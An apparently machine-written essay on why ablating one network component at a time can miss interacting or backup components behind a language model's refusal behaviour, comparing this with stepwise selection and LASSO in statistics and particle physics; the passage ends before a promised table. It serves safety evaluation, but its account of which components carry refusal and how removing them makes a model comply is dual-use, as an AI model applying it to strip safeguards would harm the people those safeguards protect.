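# Single-component ablation, interacting components and subset search in AI safety testing

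## Ablation, components and interactions

In an ablation study, an experimenter removes one part of a system, measures how the system's behaviour changes, and attributes the change to that part. In AI safety, the behaviour is often refusal, a language model's tendency to decline harmful requests, and the parts are pieces of the network that the experimenter can switch off separately. The method assumes that removing an important part alone will change the behaviour.

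The effects of removing components separately do not always add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a test set, so its refusal score is 1.00. Removing only attention head A lowers the score to 0.95, and so does removing only head B. A tester who stopped there would conclude that both heads are minor. But removing both lowers the score to 0.10. The two separate drops add up to only 0.10, while the joint drop is 0.90, so removing heads one at a time misses the other 0.80.

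How often do the components behind safety-relevant behaviour act like this pair, and does searching over sets of components find them more reliably than ablating one component at a time? A similar concern arose earlier in particle physics, where analysts commonly add or remove one amplitude (one term of the fitted model) at a time. *Model selection for amplitude analysis* (2015) offers an alternative.

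### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the pass through the layers as a running sum. Each token position has a residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each layer computes an output from the current stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus the outputs of all the earlier layers.

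Attention heads and feed-forward layers add vectors to each token's residual stream. An attention head takes information from the streams of earlier tokens and adds a transformed version to the stream of the current one. The heads in a layer run in parallel, each with its own output. A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP layer) works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number.

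At the top of the stack a matrix W_U converts the final stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, from which the model derives its probabilities for the next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out as a plain sum:

logits = (token vector + all head outputs + all feed-forward outputs) × W_U

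The effects of ablations do not generally add up, even though the components' outputs do. The effects would be roughly additive if components only wrote to the residual stream, but components also read from it. Removing an early head changes the input to every later layer, which changes those layers' outputs too. Interactions between components arise mainly in this way, although the normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer also contributes.

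Neurons are awkward units to ablate because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap (surveyed by Shi, Li and colleagues in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes the encoder as f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where x is an activation vector, f is a list of numbers and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The decoder then reconstructs the vector as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes most entries of f to zero. Each entry corresponds to a learned feature, and setting it to zero before decoding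 switches that feature off.

Shi and colleagues caution that a feature that fits a verbal description may not be one the network uses, and that an autoencoder can split one of the network's features into several entries. This splitting is a particular problem for ablation, because removing one entry leaves the others in place, which can make a single mechanism look like several redundant ones.

### Switching a component off

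A component can be turned off in several ways, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the standard definitions. Zero ablation replaces A(x), the component's output on input x, with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random. In each case, the rest of the trained network keeps its weights and continues from the altered value.

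The choice between zero and mean ablation matters quite a lot. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head's output stays close to its average of 5.0 and is 5.2 on this prompt, zero ablation shifts it by 5.2 and mean ablation by 0.2. The later layers were trained with that steady 5.0 in their input, and there is no reason to think zero is neutral for them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about its own use of zero ablation.

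Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm that replacing a component's output can do. Deletion removes the component's information about the input. Spoofing inserts false or incoherent information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or as unlike anything in training. Only the harm from deletion shows what the component was for. Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the output with the constant that does the least harm. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as doses on a single scale of displacement, with sizes that happen to depend on the data. Two experimenters can therefore disagree about the same pair of heads only because they chose different replacements.

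The attention heads in a layer pass through a shared output matrix, which mixes them before the result joins the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a natural way of coding "zero out head h" acts after this mixing, so it doesn't isolate any one head. The code has to ablate the head before the matrix is applied.

Activation patching is more selective than any of these. The idea is to replace a component's activation with its value on another, carefully chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter

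1. runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations;
2. runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one component's activation with the saved one;
3. checks how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeats this for every component of interest.

Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching a component that tracks only those facts will have no effect. Patching instead reveals the components that depend on the landmark. It can be done in two directions. Noising puts an activation from the altered prompt into the original run to see what breaks. Denoising puts an activation from the original prompt into the altered run to see what recovers. Ordinary ablation is similar to noising.

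### Measuring the damage

Studies of small models mostly score an ablation by logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one (for example, "Mary" minus "John" when the right answer is Mary). Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most because it is continuous, roughly follows the additive structure of the residual stream, and is unaffected by components that raise both names equally. Its known fault is that an ablation that damages the model indiscriminately can make the wrong answer less likely and so look like an improvement.

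Safety studies more often report a refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines, but they differ in what they count as declining. *UniSAFE* (2026) looks for phrases such as "i cannot" in the first 20 characters of the output. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has a second model grade each reply from 0 (refused, deflected or gave a non-answer) to 100 (answered directly). These two methods can give very different results under ablation. If removing a component makes the model output gibberish, the phrase search will find no refusal, while a judge that follows its instructions should give the output a 0, the same score as a refusal.

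People also want a safe model to answer harmless prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures refusals of harmless prompts separately from compliance with harmful ones, since a model can look safe by refusing every prompt.

### Interaction and its sign

Define the damage D as the score of the intact model minus the score after an ablation. The interaction between components A and B is then

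I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

In the opening case this is 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.80. The interaction is positive when removing both components hurts more than the single results predict, and negative when it hurts less. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention, as does the interaction measure in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026). However, the theoretical quantity behind the latter measure has the opposite sign, so comparing numbers across papers requires checking the sign convention first.

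The table gives invented scores for five kinds of pair.

| Structure | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.80 |
| Separate contributions | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Serial dependence | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
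| Cancellation, B constant | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation, B follows A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | +0.30 |

Two components are redundant when either can produce the behaviour alone. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. The roles can be unequal, as with a backup component, which has little effect in the intact network and becomes important only once another component is removed. Self-repair is the partial recovery of the behaviour after a removal, as the remaining components change their contributions.

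Serial dependence means that the behaviour needs both components, as when a later head works on what an earlier head has written. Chen and colleagues call this an AND gate, and they call separate contributions an ADDER. Single ablations find both members of a serially dependent pair but overcount the damage, which adds up to 1.80 in the table although the behaviour had only 0.90 to lose. Heimersheim and Nanda use hypothetical circuits to show that denoising reverses the pattern. Restoring one member of an AND pair recovers nothing, whereas restoring either member of an OR pair recovers the behaviour.

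Cancellation means that two components push the output in opposite directions. If B's push is constant, single ablations work, and removing B raises the score. They can mislead when B's push depends on A's. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what others have written by adding its negative. In the last row, A contributes 0.40, but B subtracts 0.30 whenever A is present. Removing A also removes B's effect, so the score falls by only 0.10. The interaction is positive even though B could never do A's job, so a positive interaction alone doesn't establish redundancy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* adds that a single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that was already responding in proportion to its input.

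The choice of score can also create an interaction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the logit for refusing exceeds the logit for complying. The refusal logit leads by 3.0, and A and B each independently add 2.0 to that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 1.0, so the model still refuses. Removing both leaves −1.0, so it complies. Measured in logits, the damage from removing A, B and both is 2.0, 2.0 and 4.0, and the interaction is zero. Measured by refusal rate, the damage is 0, 0 and 1, and the pair looks perfectly redundant. The opening case could therefore involve either real redundancy or independent contributions to a lead that must fall below a threshold, and we cannot tell which from the four refusal scores.

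The same problem can occur with more than two components. If any one of three heads is enough to produce a refusal, removing one or two of them will have no effect, and only removing all three will show that they matter. Gong and colleagues handle such cases by splitting the effect of a joint ablation into single effects, pair interactions, triple interactions and so on up to the size of the set.

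### Why testing goes one component at a time

The main reason for testing components one at a time is the number of possible combinations. Testing every attention head singly takes one ablation per head, so the total is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer (*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, 2026). GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bench, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 single tests, 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and more than 10^43 possible subsets. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026) and therefore 523,776 pairs. Each test means running the model over a whole set of prompts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers, and testing the triples in GPT-2 small alone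 would take nearly ten times that number. The problem is worse for learned features, since a dictionary of one million features contains about 500 billion pairs.

Limited compute can't be the whole explanation, though. Ten thousand short runs of a model as small as GPT-2 are feasible, yet people still test its heads one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as normal practice for exploration, with many components patched together only once there is a hypothesis to confirm. Ablating a single component also seems easy to interpret. *NanoResearch* (2026), which describes a system that automates research, includes the rule "Do not combine multiple changes in one ablation", on the grounds that combining them makes attribution impossible. This is good advice for components that contribute separately, but it rules out ablating heads A and B together, which is the only experiment that would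 have found them in the opening case.

### Removing a whole safety measure

"Ablation" can also mean removing a whole safety measure from a system (an input filter, for instance) or one ingredient from a training recipe, rather than switching off a head inside a trained model. The developer then compares the result with the full version. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two usual designs. Leave-one-out starts from the full system and removes one part at a time. Add-one-in starts from a baseline and adds the parts one after another, keeping those already added. The paper also warns that a clean ablation does not show that the parts are independent.

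The interaction formula applies unchanged, and one-at-a-time tests still miss the same interactions. If a filter and a round of refusal training stop the same attacks, leave-one-out will make both look unnecessary. If two measures help only in combination, adding either one to the bare baseline will show no gain. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) raises this second case against one-at-a-time designs. Testing every combination is much more manageable here, since four measures have only 16 combinations, including the one with everything switched off.

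Each combination may take far more time and compute to test, however. An experimenter can switch off a filter quickly, but properly removing a training ingredient means retraining the model without it. The new model may learn the same behaviour from the remaining ingredients, whereas ablating a head leaves the other weights unchanged. A training recipe can therefore work well without an ingredient, even if a model trained with that ingredient depends on the heads that carry its effects.

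## Stepwise selection in statistics and particle physics

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before anyone ablated a neural network, when they had to choose which measurements to include in a model that predicts an outcome. Thirty candidate measurements have about a billion subsets, so statisticians have often changed the model one term at a time instead of testing every subset.

Forward stepwise selection starts with an empty model. At each step it adds the candidate that most improves the fit alongside the terms already chosen, then re-estimates all the coefficients. Backward elimination starts with every candidate in the model and at each step drops the one whose removal worsens the fit least, again re-estimating the rest. Most users also set a threshold, so they stop adding terms when the best remaining candidate would improve the fit too little, or stop removing them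 when dropping even the least useful term would worsen it too much.

### A pair that forward selection misses

Suppose we want to know how much people ate at dinner, and we have their weight after the meal (x1) and before it (x2). The answer is y = x1 − x2. Rescale both weights to have variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.99. Then

- the variance of y is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02;
- the covariance of y with x1 is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01;
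- the share of y's variance that x1 explains alone is 0.01² / 0.02 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The same goes for x2. The two weights together explain everything, although each is nearly useless alone. Forward selection with a threshold of 1% stops immediately and returns an empty model. A significance test at the usual 5% level does no better in small samples, since x1 would typically need about 770 observations to pass.

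The failure is due as much to the threshold as to the one-at-a-time search. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) defines forward selection without a threshold, so it produces a subset of every size. With only these two candidates, that version adds one weight, then the other, and fits perfectly. But in a sample of 100 people, each irrelevant measurement explains about 1% of the variance by chance, so if dozens of them are also candidates, some will probably enter first.

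Backward elimination correctly keeps both weights in this pair, because it starts with both and removing either one would cut the explained variance from 100% to 0.5%.

Ordinary ablation also starts from the complete system, so it would find this pair too. The two weights form an AND pair, which forward selection misses just as denoising does. Single ablations can mislead in the reverse case, where y = x1 + x2 with the same correlation of 0.99. Each predictor alone explains 99.5% of the variance, so removing either one from the full model lowers the explained variance by only 0.5 percentage points. A table of single removals would make both predictors look unimportant.

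Backward elimination also handles this case, because it takes a second step. After x1 is removed and the model is refitted, the second step shows that removing x2 would lose the remaining 99.5%. A tester who ablates each attention head once, always starting from the intact network, performs only the first step of backward elimination.

### Charging for every term

The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, fits all the candidates at once and charges for the size of each coefficient. It minimises

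loss + λ × (|b1| + |b2| + …)

where b1, b2 and so on are the coefficients and λ sets the price. The absolute values are what make it select. However small a coefficient gets, shrinking it a little further always saves the same amount, so a term that isn't worth its price goes all the way to zero. Ridge regression charges for squared coefficients instead. That charge fades near zero, so ridge regression leaves many small coefficients in the model.

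In the dinner example, the coefficients are b and −b by symmetry. If the loss is half the variance that the model leaves unexplained, the LASSO minimises 0.01(1 − b)² + 2λb, which gives b = 1 − 100λ. It therefore keeps both weights when λ is below 0.01 and drops both at once when λ reaches 0.01. A single predictor with variance 1 that explained y perfectly would stay in the model until λ reached 0.14. The pair is dropped sooner because it needs two coefficients of size 1 to produce an output with a standard deviation of only 0.14, so its penalty is large relative to its output. The LASSO fits the two weights together, but it will still drop them if the rest of the problem requires a λ of 0.01 or more.

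The lasso has a different problem with duplicates. If x1 and x2 are identical and y = x1 + x2, the coefficient pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit equally well and have the same penalty, so the formula doesn't determine which pair to use. With near-duplicates, which one stays in the model depends on small random variations in the data.

### Interference between amplitudes

Particle physicists have a further reason to distrust one-at-a-time selection. An unstable particle can often decay into the same final particles by several routes, through different short-lived intermediate particles called resonances. Each route has an amplitude, a complex number with a size and a phase. Detectors record only the intensity, which is the squared magnitude of the sum of the amplitudes. In an amplitude analysis, physicists try to infer the routes from the pattern of observed decays.

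For two amplitudes A and B with a phase difference φ,

|A + B|² = |A|² + |B|² + 2|A||B| cos φ

If the two amplitudes have sizes 1 and 0.1 and the same phase, the intensity is 1.21. The large amplitude alone contributes 1.00, the small one alone contributes 0.01, and the cross term contributes the remaining 0.20. Most of the small amplitude's contribution therefore comes from its interference with the large one. If the phases are opposite, the cross term is −0.20 and the intensity falls to 0.81.

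The interaction formula from the previous section gives the cross term with its sign reversed. When the phases agree, removing the large amplitude lowers the total by 1.20, removing the small one lowers it by 0.21, and removing both lowers it by 1.21, so the interaction is −0.20. The sign is reversed because each single removal eliminates the cross term, so adding their effects counts it twice, while removing both amplitudes eliminates it once.

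Forward selection would handle this particular pair well. It would select the large amplitude first, and the small one would then add 0.21 to the intensity. The method can fail when neither amplitude is large. Two amplitudes of 0.1 with the same phase add 0.01 each to the intensity, but 0.04 together. If the threshold is 0.02, forward selection adds neither, although the pair together would exceed the threshold.

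In *Model selection for amplitude analysis*, Guegan, Hardin, Stevens and Williams object to stepwise selection because an amplitude's most important contribution may be its interference with another, and a stepwise procedure may never try the two in the same model. They also cite a statistics textbook for the view that stepwise selection often gives an over-simplified model, and add that it takes a lot of computing time on large datasets.

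### The simulated decay

The alternative that Guegan and colleagues propose is a LASSO for amplitudes. It minimises

−2 log L + λ × Σ √(∫ |a_i A_i|²)

Here L is the likelihood of the data, A_i describes how amplitude i varies over the possible outcomes of the decay, and a_i is its complex coefficient. The integral is the intensity that amplitude i would produce alone, and its square root is the amplitude's overall size, which replaces |b|. The same kind of penalty applies to a non-resonant term, which describes decays that pass through no resonance.

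The penalty depends on each amplitude's own size and ignores the cross terms. A weak amplitude that interferes strongly therefore gets a small penalty. In the first example above, the small amplitude is penalized for a size of 0.1 but changes the intensity by 0.21. Two large amplitudes that nearly cancel get a large penalty, like the two weights in the dinner example.

To choose λ, Guegan and colleagues fit the data at many values and compare the results by one of two scores, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

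AIC = −2 log L + 2r

BIC = −2 log L + r log n

Lower values of both AIC and BIC are better. Here n is the number of events and r is the number of amplitudes with a fit fraction above 0.001. An amplitude's fit fraction is its own intensity divided by the total. With 25,000 events, log n is about 10, so the penalty for each extra amplitude is roughly five times as large in BIC as in AIC, and minimizing BIC tends to give a simpler model. Raising or lowering the 0.001 cut-off tenfold barely changed the best λ.

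They tested this on an invented particle that decays into three others. The true model had five resonant amplitudes and a non-resonant term. They included 35 extraneous amplitudes in the fit and analysed the data in separate slices of mass, with 500 to 25,000 events each. Without a penalty, the fit gave several extraneous amplitudes sizeable contributions, especially in slices with few events. In the slice where they studied the choice of λ, both AIC and BIC were lowest near λ = 1. As λ approached 100, the penalty drove even the true amplitudes towards zero.

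The table gives the fit fractions of the five true amplitudes in per cent, as means and standard deviations over 1,000 simulated datasets. The fractions need not add up to 100 because they leave out the cross terms.

| True value | Fit with true amplitudes only | Extraneous amplitudes added, no penalty | Extraneous amplitudes added, LASSO with BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.74 | 41.78 ± 0.76 | 40.37 ± 1.73 | 41.83 ± 0.86 |
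| 10.55 | 10.12 ± 0.52 | 10.58 ± 0.96 | 10.11 ± 0.71 |
| 49.21 | 48.67 ± 0.91 | 53.40 ± 5.87 | 48.04 ± 2.62 |
| 86.58 | 86.64 ± 0.40 | 86.47 ± 1.01 | 86.5 ± 0.77 |
| 1.77 | 1.90 ± 0.23 | 1.62 ± 0.42 | 1.60 ± 0.40 |

Guegan and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes the fractions more precise and less biased. Precision improved for all five fractions, but the average moved closer to the true value for only three, and the weakest amplitude barely improved. The penalty helped most for the amplitude with a true value of 49.21, cutting the spread by more than half and removing most of the bias.

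The penalty was very good at preventing false discoveries. In a further test on 100,000 simulated datasets, a simple automatic rule for spotting resonances accepted at least one extraneous amplitude as a candidate in nearly every dataset without the penalty, but in only about 1% of datasets with it.

They also tried a second true model with six additional real resonances, each with a fit fraction below 1%. The estimates for the five main amplitudes remained accurate, but the published results don't show whether the fit found the six small ones. Guegan and colleagues treat these as contributions of no interest to the analyst. A safety tester looking for minor components that matter in combination would want to know whether the fit found the small resonances.

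They also did not run stepwise selection. They compared three fits: one with only the true amplitudes, one with all the amplitudes and no penalty, and one with all the amplitudes and a penalty. The comparison shows that penalised selection beats no selection. To argue that it also beats stepwise selection, they rely on the interference argument and the textbook, and they do not estimate how often a stepwise search would miss an interfering pair.

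### Use on real decays

Other physicists soon took up the method. d'Argent, Skidmore and colleagues (2017), in *Amplitude Analyses of D⁰ → π⁺π⁻π⁺π⁻ and D⁰ → K⁺K⁻π⁺π⁻ Decays*, studied about 7,000 decays of the D⁰ meson into four pions. Citing Guegan and colleagues, they rejected building the model stepwise and applied the LASSO to nearly the whole pool of candidate amplitudes. They used BIC to set the penalty strength, λ, to 28. They kept the amplitudes with fit fractions above 0.5%, and any cut-off between 0.1% and 1% would have selected the same set. They dropped the penalty for the final fit because it would have biased the uncertainties.

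The selection still needed human judgement. Some groups of candidates had the same angular distribution, and fitting them together tended to produce artificially large interference. d'Argent and colleagues therefore allowed only one member of each group at a time and repeated the selection for each choice. The LASSO's difficulty with near-duplicates appeared in the decay to two kaons and two pions, where the fit couldn't tell two excited kaons apart, so the researchers put one in the main model and the other in an alternative.

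An earlier version of the four-pion analysis shows how much such decisions can matter. *Amplitude analysis of D⁰ → π⁺π⁻π⁺π⁻ decays using CLEO-c data* (d'Argent, Benton and colleagues, 2016) reported preliminary results with 18 components at λ = 20. Two of the 18 involved a particular decay of the π(1300) resonance. The 2017 analysis ended up with 16 components. It left that decay out of the main model because including it produced large destructive interference, which the team considered unphysical.

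*Analysis of the decay D⁰ → K⁰ₛK⁺K⁻* (Ablikim, Achasov and colleagues, 2020) adds the objection that in stepwise selection, the order in which an analyst adds or removes resonances can change which ones remain. The team used a similar penalty with a version of AIC adjusted for sample size, and kept six resonances. In their fit, the neutral a₀(980) has a fit fraction of 90% and its charged partner 34%, but there is a large cancellation between them, with a cross term of about −75%.

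However, Ablikim and colleagues suspect that two of the six resonances are artefacts caused by the model's imperfect description of some regions of the data. They therefore also report a basic model with only three resonances, which fits about as well (its goodness-of-fit probability is 68%, against 71% for the full model). A penalty can apparently leave false terms in a model when the candidate list lacks a good description of the real structure.

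The method can also work in stages. In *Measurement of the CKM angle γ and B⁰ₛ-B̄⁰ₛ mixing frequency* (2020), the physicists needed two amplitude models, one for each of two kinds of quark transition in the same decay. They first used the LASSO and BIC to make a shortlist from a simplified fit with a single combined amplitude. They then put the shortlist in both models and fitted the full data, with a separate penalty on each model. *Quark mass dependence of hadron resonances* (2022) uses the LASSO outside the study of decays, to drop parameters from fits to lattice data.

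Some analysts still select components by hand. *Rare Beauty and Charm Decays* (2024) describes a fit that includes only well-established resonances and a non-resonant term, which the analysts added because it improved the fit.

### The baryon study

Landay, Mai and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the Minimal Spectrum of Excited Baryons*, come closest to a test of forward against backward selection with a known answer. They simulated a reaction with four resonances and gave the fit ten candidates to choose from. Their "forward selection" is a LASSO that starts at a high penalty, λ = 10, and lowers it in steps of 0.5, so that resonances appear as the penalty falls. This differs from stepwise forward selection. The model with the best BIC was at λ = 4 and contained all four true resonances and one false one.

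The backward version started from the forward run's solution at λ = 0 and raised the penalty again. Its best model, at λ = 6, had exactly the four true resonances. A greedier variant, which permanently deleted any resonance whose coupling fell below 0.001, also found exactly those four. The result depends on where the search starts because this fit has several local minima. In linear regression the direction would make no difference, because the LASSO has a single minimum.

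Forward selection thus recovered the whole spectrum with one false positive, which is encouraging for searches that move through models in one direction. The result is little evidence about testing terms one at a time against a threshold, because every run applied a penalty to all ten candidates together.

Landay and colleagues then applied the LASSO to real data on kaons striking protons, with 21 known resonances as candidates. It selected ten, including all three that an earlier analysis had chosen by starting from the best-established resonances and trying many combinations by hand. Five of the other seven have the lowest rating in the standard tables. Nobody knows the true list, so the extra seven may be real or false. Landay and colleagues note that the result depends on their model of the background and on holding the masses and widths fixed.

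They also switched off each of the ten resonances in turn, which is very close to a single ablation. The full model's χ² per degree of freedom, a measure of misfit, was 2.25. It rose to 5.59 without the most important resonance and to only 2.26 without the least important. Removing the Σ(2265) raised it to just 2.35, although that resonance is needed to reproduce a visible bump in the data. An overall score can make a component look minor even when it is responsible for a specific feature. The same could happen with a refusal rate averaged over many kinds of request.

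### How the methods compare in general

The statistical evidence is more favourable to stepwise selection than the physicists are. Hastie and colleagues compared it in simulations with the LASSO and with best subset selection, which finds the best-fitting subset of each size. Most statisticians had considered best subset selection impractical beyond about thirty predictors. In 2016 Bertsimas, King and Mazumder used modern optimisation software to solve much larger cases, and reported that best subset selection consistently predicted better than both other methods.

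Hastie and colleagues repeated and extended those simulations and reached a different conclusion. Forward stepwise selection, which adds one term at a time, performed similarly throughout to best subset selection, which searches over all subsets. Whether best subset selection or the LASSO performed better depended mostly on the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise.

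When the data are noisy, stepwise and best subset selection tend to fit the noise, and the LASSO's shrinkage protects against this. When the signal is strong, the shrinkage only distorts good estimates. In examples from Hastie and colleagues, the LASSO was the most accurate method at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7 with moderately correlated predictors, and the least accurate at a ratio of 2 with uncorrelated predictors. The earlier simulations had used ratios from about 2 to 10. Hastie and colleagues consider that range unrealistic for noisy observational data, since a ratio of 6 would mean that the predictors explain 86% of the variance.

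The overall winner was the relaxed LASSO, which uses the penalty to choose the terms and then undoes some or all of the shrinkage:

coefficient = γ × (LASSO estimate) + (1 − γ) × (unpenalised estimate on the chosen terms)

with γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 amounts to dropping the penalty in the final fit, as the amplitude analysts do.

These rankings are for prediction accuracy, and a model can predict well with the wrong member of a correlated pair. The correlations in those two examples were also far below the 0.99 at which forward selection fails in the dinner example. Still, the results undercut any general claim that a penalty beats a stepwise search. They may even favour stepwise methods for ablation, because a network with random sampling turned off gives nearly the same output every time it runs on the same prompts, and most of the noise comes from the choice of prompts.

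### Where the analogy with ablation breaks down

A stepwise procedure re-estimates the remaining terms after every change, whereas an ablation leaves them unchanged, and this can greatly alter the result. Take y = x1 + x2 again, with a correlation of 0.99, and remove x1. With refitting, the coefficient on x2 rises from 1 to 1.99 and the model loses only 0.5% of the variance. With the coefficient frozen at 1, the error is x1, and the model loses 1/3.98, or 25%, of the variance. For y = x1 − x2, removing x1 without refitting leaves an error with 50 times the variance of y, which is far worse than having no model.

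Refitting hides redundancy that a frozen model would partly reveal. Ablating a neural network falls between the two, because the weights stay fixed but self-repair can make up some of the loss. Retraining a model without one ingredient is much closer to a stepwise refit.

The goals differ too. Physicists want the simplest model that explains the data, so when two terms explain the same effect, dropping one serves that goal. Someone checking a safety mechanism may need to know about both of two redundant components, because the spare could keep the behaviour going after the other fails, or give an attacker a second target. Pruning a network down to a small circuit, by a threshold or a penalty, also favours leaving out the spare.

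Interference is also simpler than the interactions in a network. When three amplitudes combine, the intensity has three individual terms and three cross terms, but no term that involves all three. For ten amplitudes with fixed coefficients, 10 individual terms and 45 cross terms determine the intensity for all 1,024 subsets. Interactions among attention heads are not limited to pairs. In the previous section's example of three interchangeable heads, the effect of removing all three cannot be predicted from the single and paired results. Fractional factorial designs save runs by assuming that most such higher-order interactions are small. That assumption has to be checked for networks, whereas for amplitudes it follows from the physics.

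## What single ablations can and cannot determine

Interactions in a network can involve more than two components, so a tester needs a way to account for the damage from removing a whole set of them.

### Splitting up the damage from a joint ablation

For three components A, B and C, the damage from removing all of them is

D(A, B, C) = D(A) + D(B) + D(C) + I(A, B) + I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C)

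The pair interactions have the same definition as before. The last term is whatever the singles and pairs leave over:

I(A, B, C) = D(A, B, C) − D(A, B) − D(A, C) − D(B, C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

Mathematicians call this a Möbius expansion. For n components, it has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, one for each non-empty subset. The table lists the terms for three small circuits, where the score is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

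| What the behaviour needs | Damage from A, B, C singly | Damage from AB, AC, BC | Damage from all three | Interactions AB, AC, BC | Triple interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | +1 |
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1, −1, −1 | +1 |
| C, and either A or B | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | +1, 0, 0 | −1 |

The first two circuits are opposites, yet both have a triple interaction of +1. The interaction's sign is a rough guide to the structure of a pair, but not to that of larger sets.

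Single ablations give only three of the seven terms here, and that fraction shrinks rapidly as the number of components grows. The expansion is an identity that holds for any damage values, so the single terms don't constrain the others.

The range of the score slightly limits what the interaction can be. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the intact model scores 1, the joint damage must lie between 0 and 1. Two heads that each do 0.9 damage alone must then have an interaction of −0.8 or lower, so single ablations are enough to prove that they interact. Two heads that each do 0.05 damage, as in the opening case, could have an interaction anywhere from −0.1 to +0.9, so small single damages can't rule out an interaction.

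Gong and colleagues show how to measure the missing terms together instead of one at a time. Their method removes A and B first, then measures how much further damage removing C does. The difference between this and C's damage in the intact model is exactly I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C). In the first circuit, C's damage rises from 0 to 1. Screening every candidate against one removed set takes only two passes over the test prompts per candidate, plus two shared passes.

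The tester has to choose which set of components to remove. If a tester removes only A from the first circuit, B and C both still appear to have no effect. The method also gives only the sum of the terms, and those terms can cancel each other out.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can leave no trace at all in the usual tests of an intact model. Their proof is a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary components are present and 0 when they are absent. Let b be the activation of a backup and n the activation of an irrelevant component. Both activations are normally 1, and ablation sets them to 0. The model's logits are

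z = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is some fixed change to the logits, such as a push towards refusing. The irrelevant component appears nowhere in the formula. The table gives the value of the square bracket, which is the strength of the push.

| State of the model | Nothing else removed | b also removed | n also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary components present (q = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
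| Primary components absent (q = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, and removing either one changes nothing. Their gradients are also equal, because the derivative of the logits with respect to b is (1 − q)w, which is zero while q = 1, and the derivative with respect to n is always zero. Any score that depends only on a component's activation, derivative and single-ablation effect must therefore rank b and n equally, even though the whole behaviour depends on b once the primary components are removed.

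The proof covers only information about one component at a time, on one set of prompts, so other evidence could still reveal the backup. The bracket expands to q + b − qb, whose mixed second derivative with respect to q and b is −1, so a test of the pair could detect the backup even in the intact model. A prompt on which the primary components are inactive would also expose it. Perfect dormancy is the extreme case, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, and real backups can retain some signal.

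The expression q + b − qb, however, is symmetric in q and b. Removing the primary components alone has no effect, because b compensates for the entire loss. Someone who tested the primary set, the backup and the irrelevant component separately would conclude that none of them matters.

### Removing one component or restoring one

Restoring components instead of ablating them would find this backup. When the primary components and the backup are all ablated, restoring only the backup brings the behaviour back. The table compares ablation and restoration for an OR pair and an AND pair, with a pair of separate contributors for reference.

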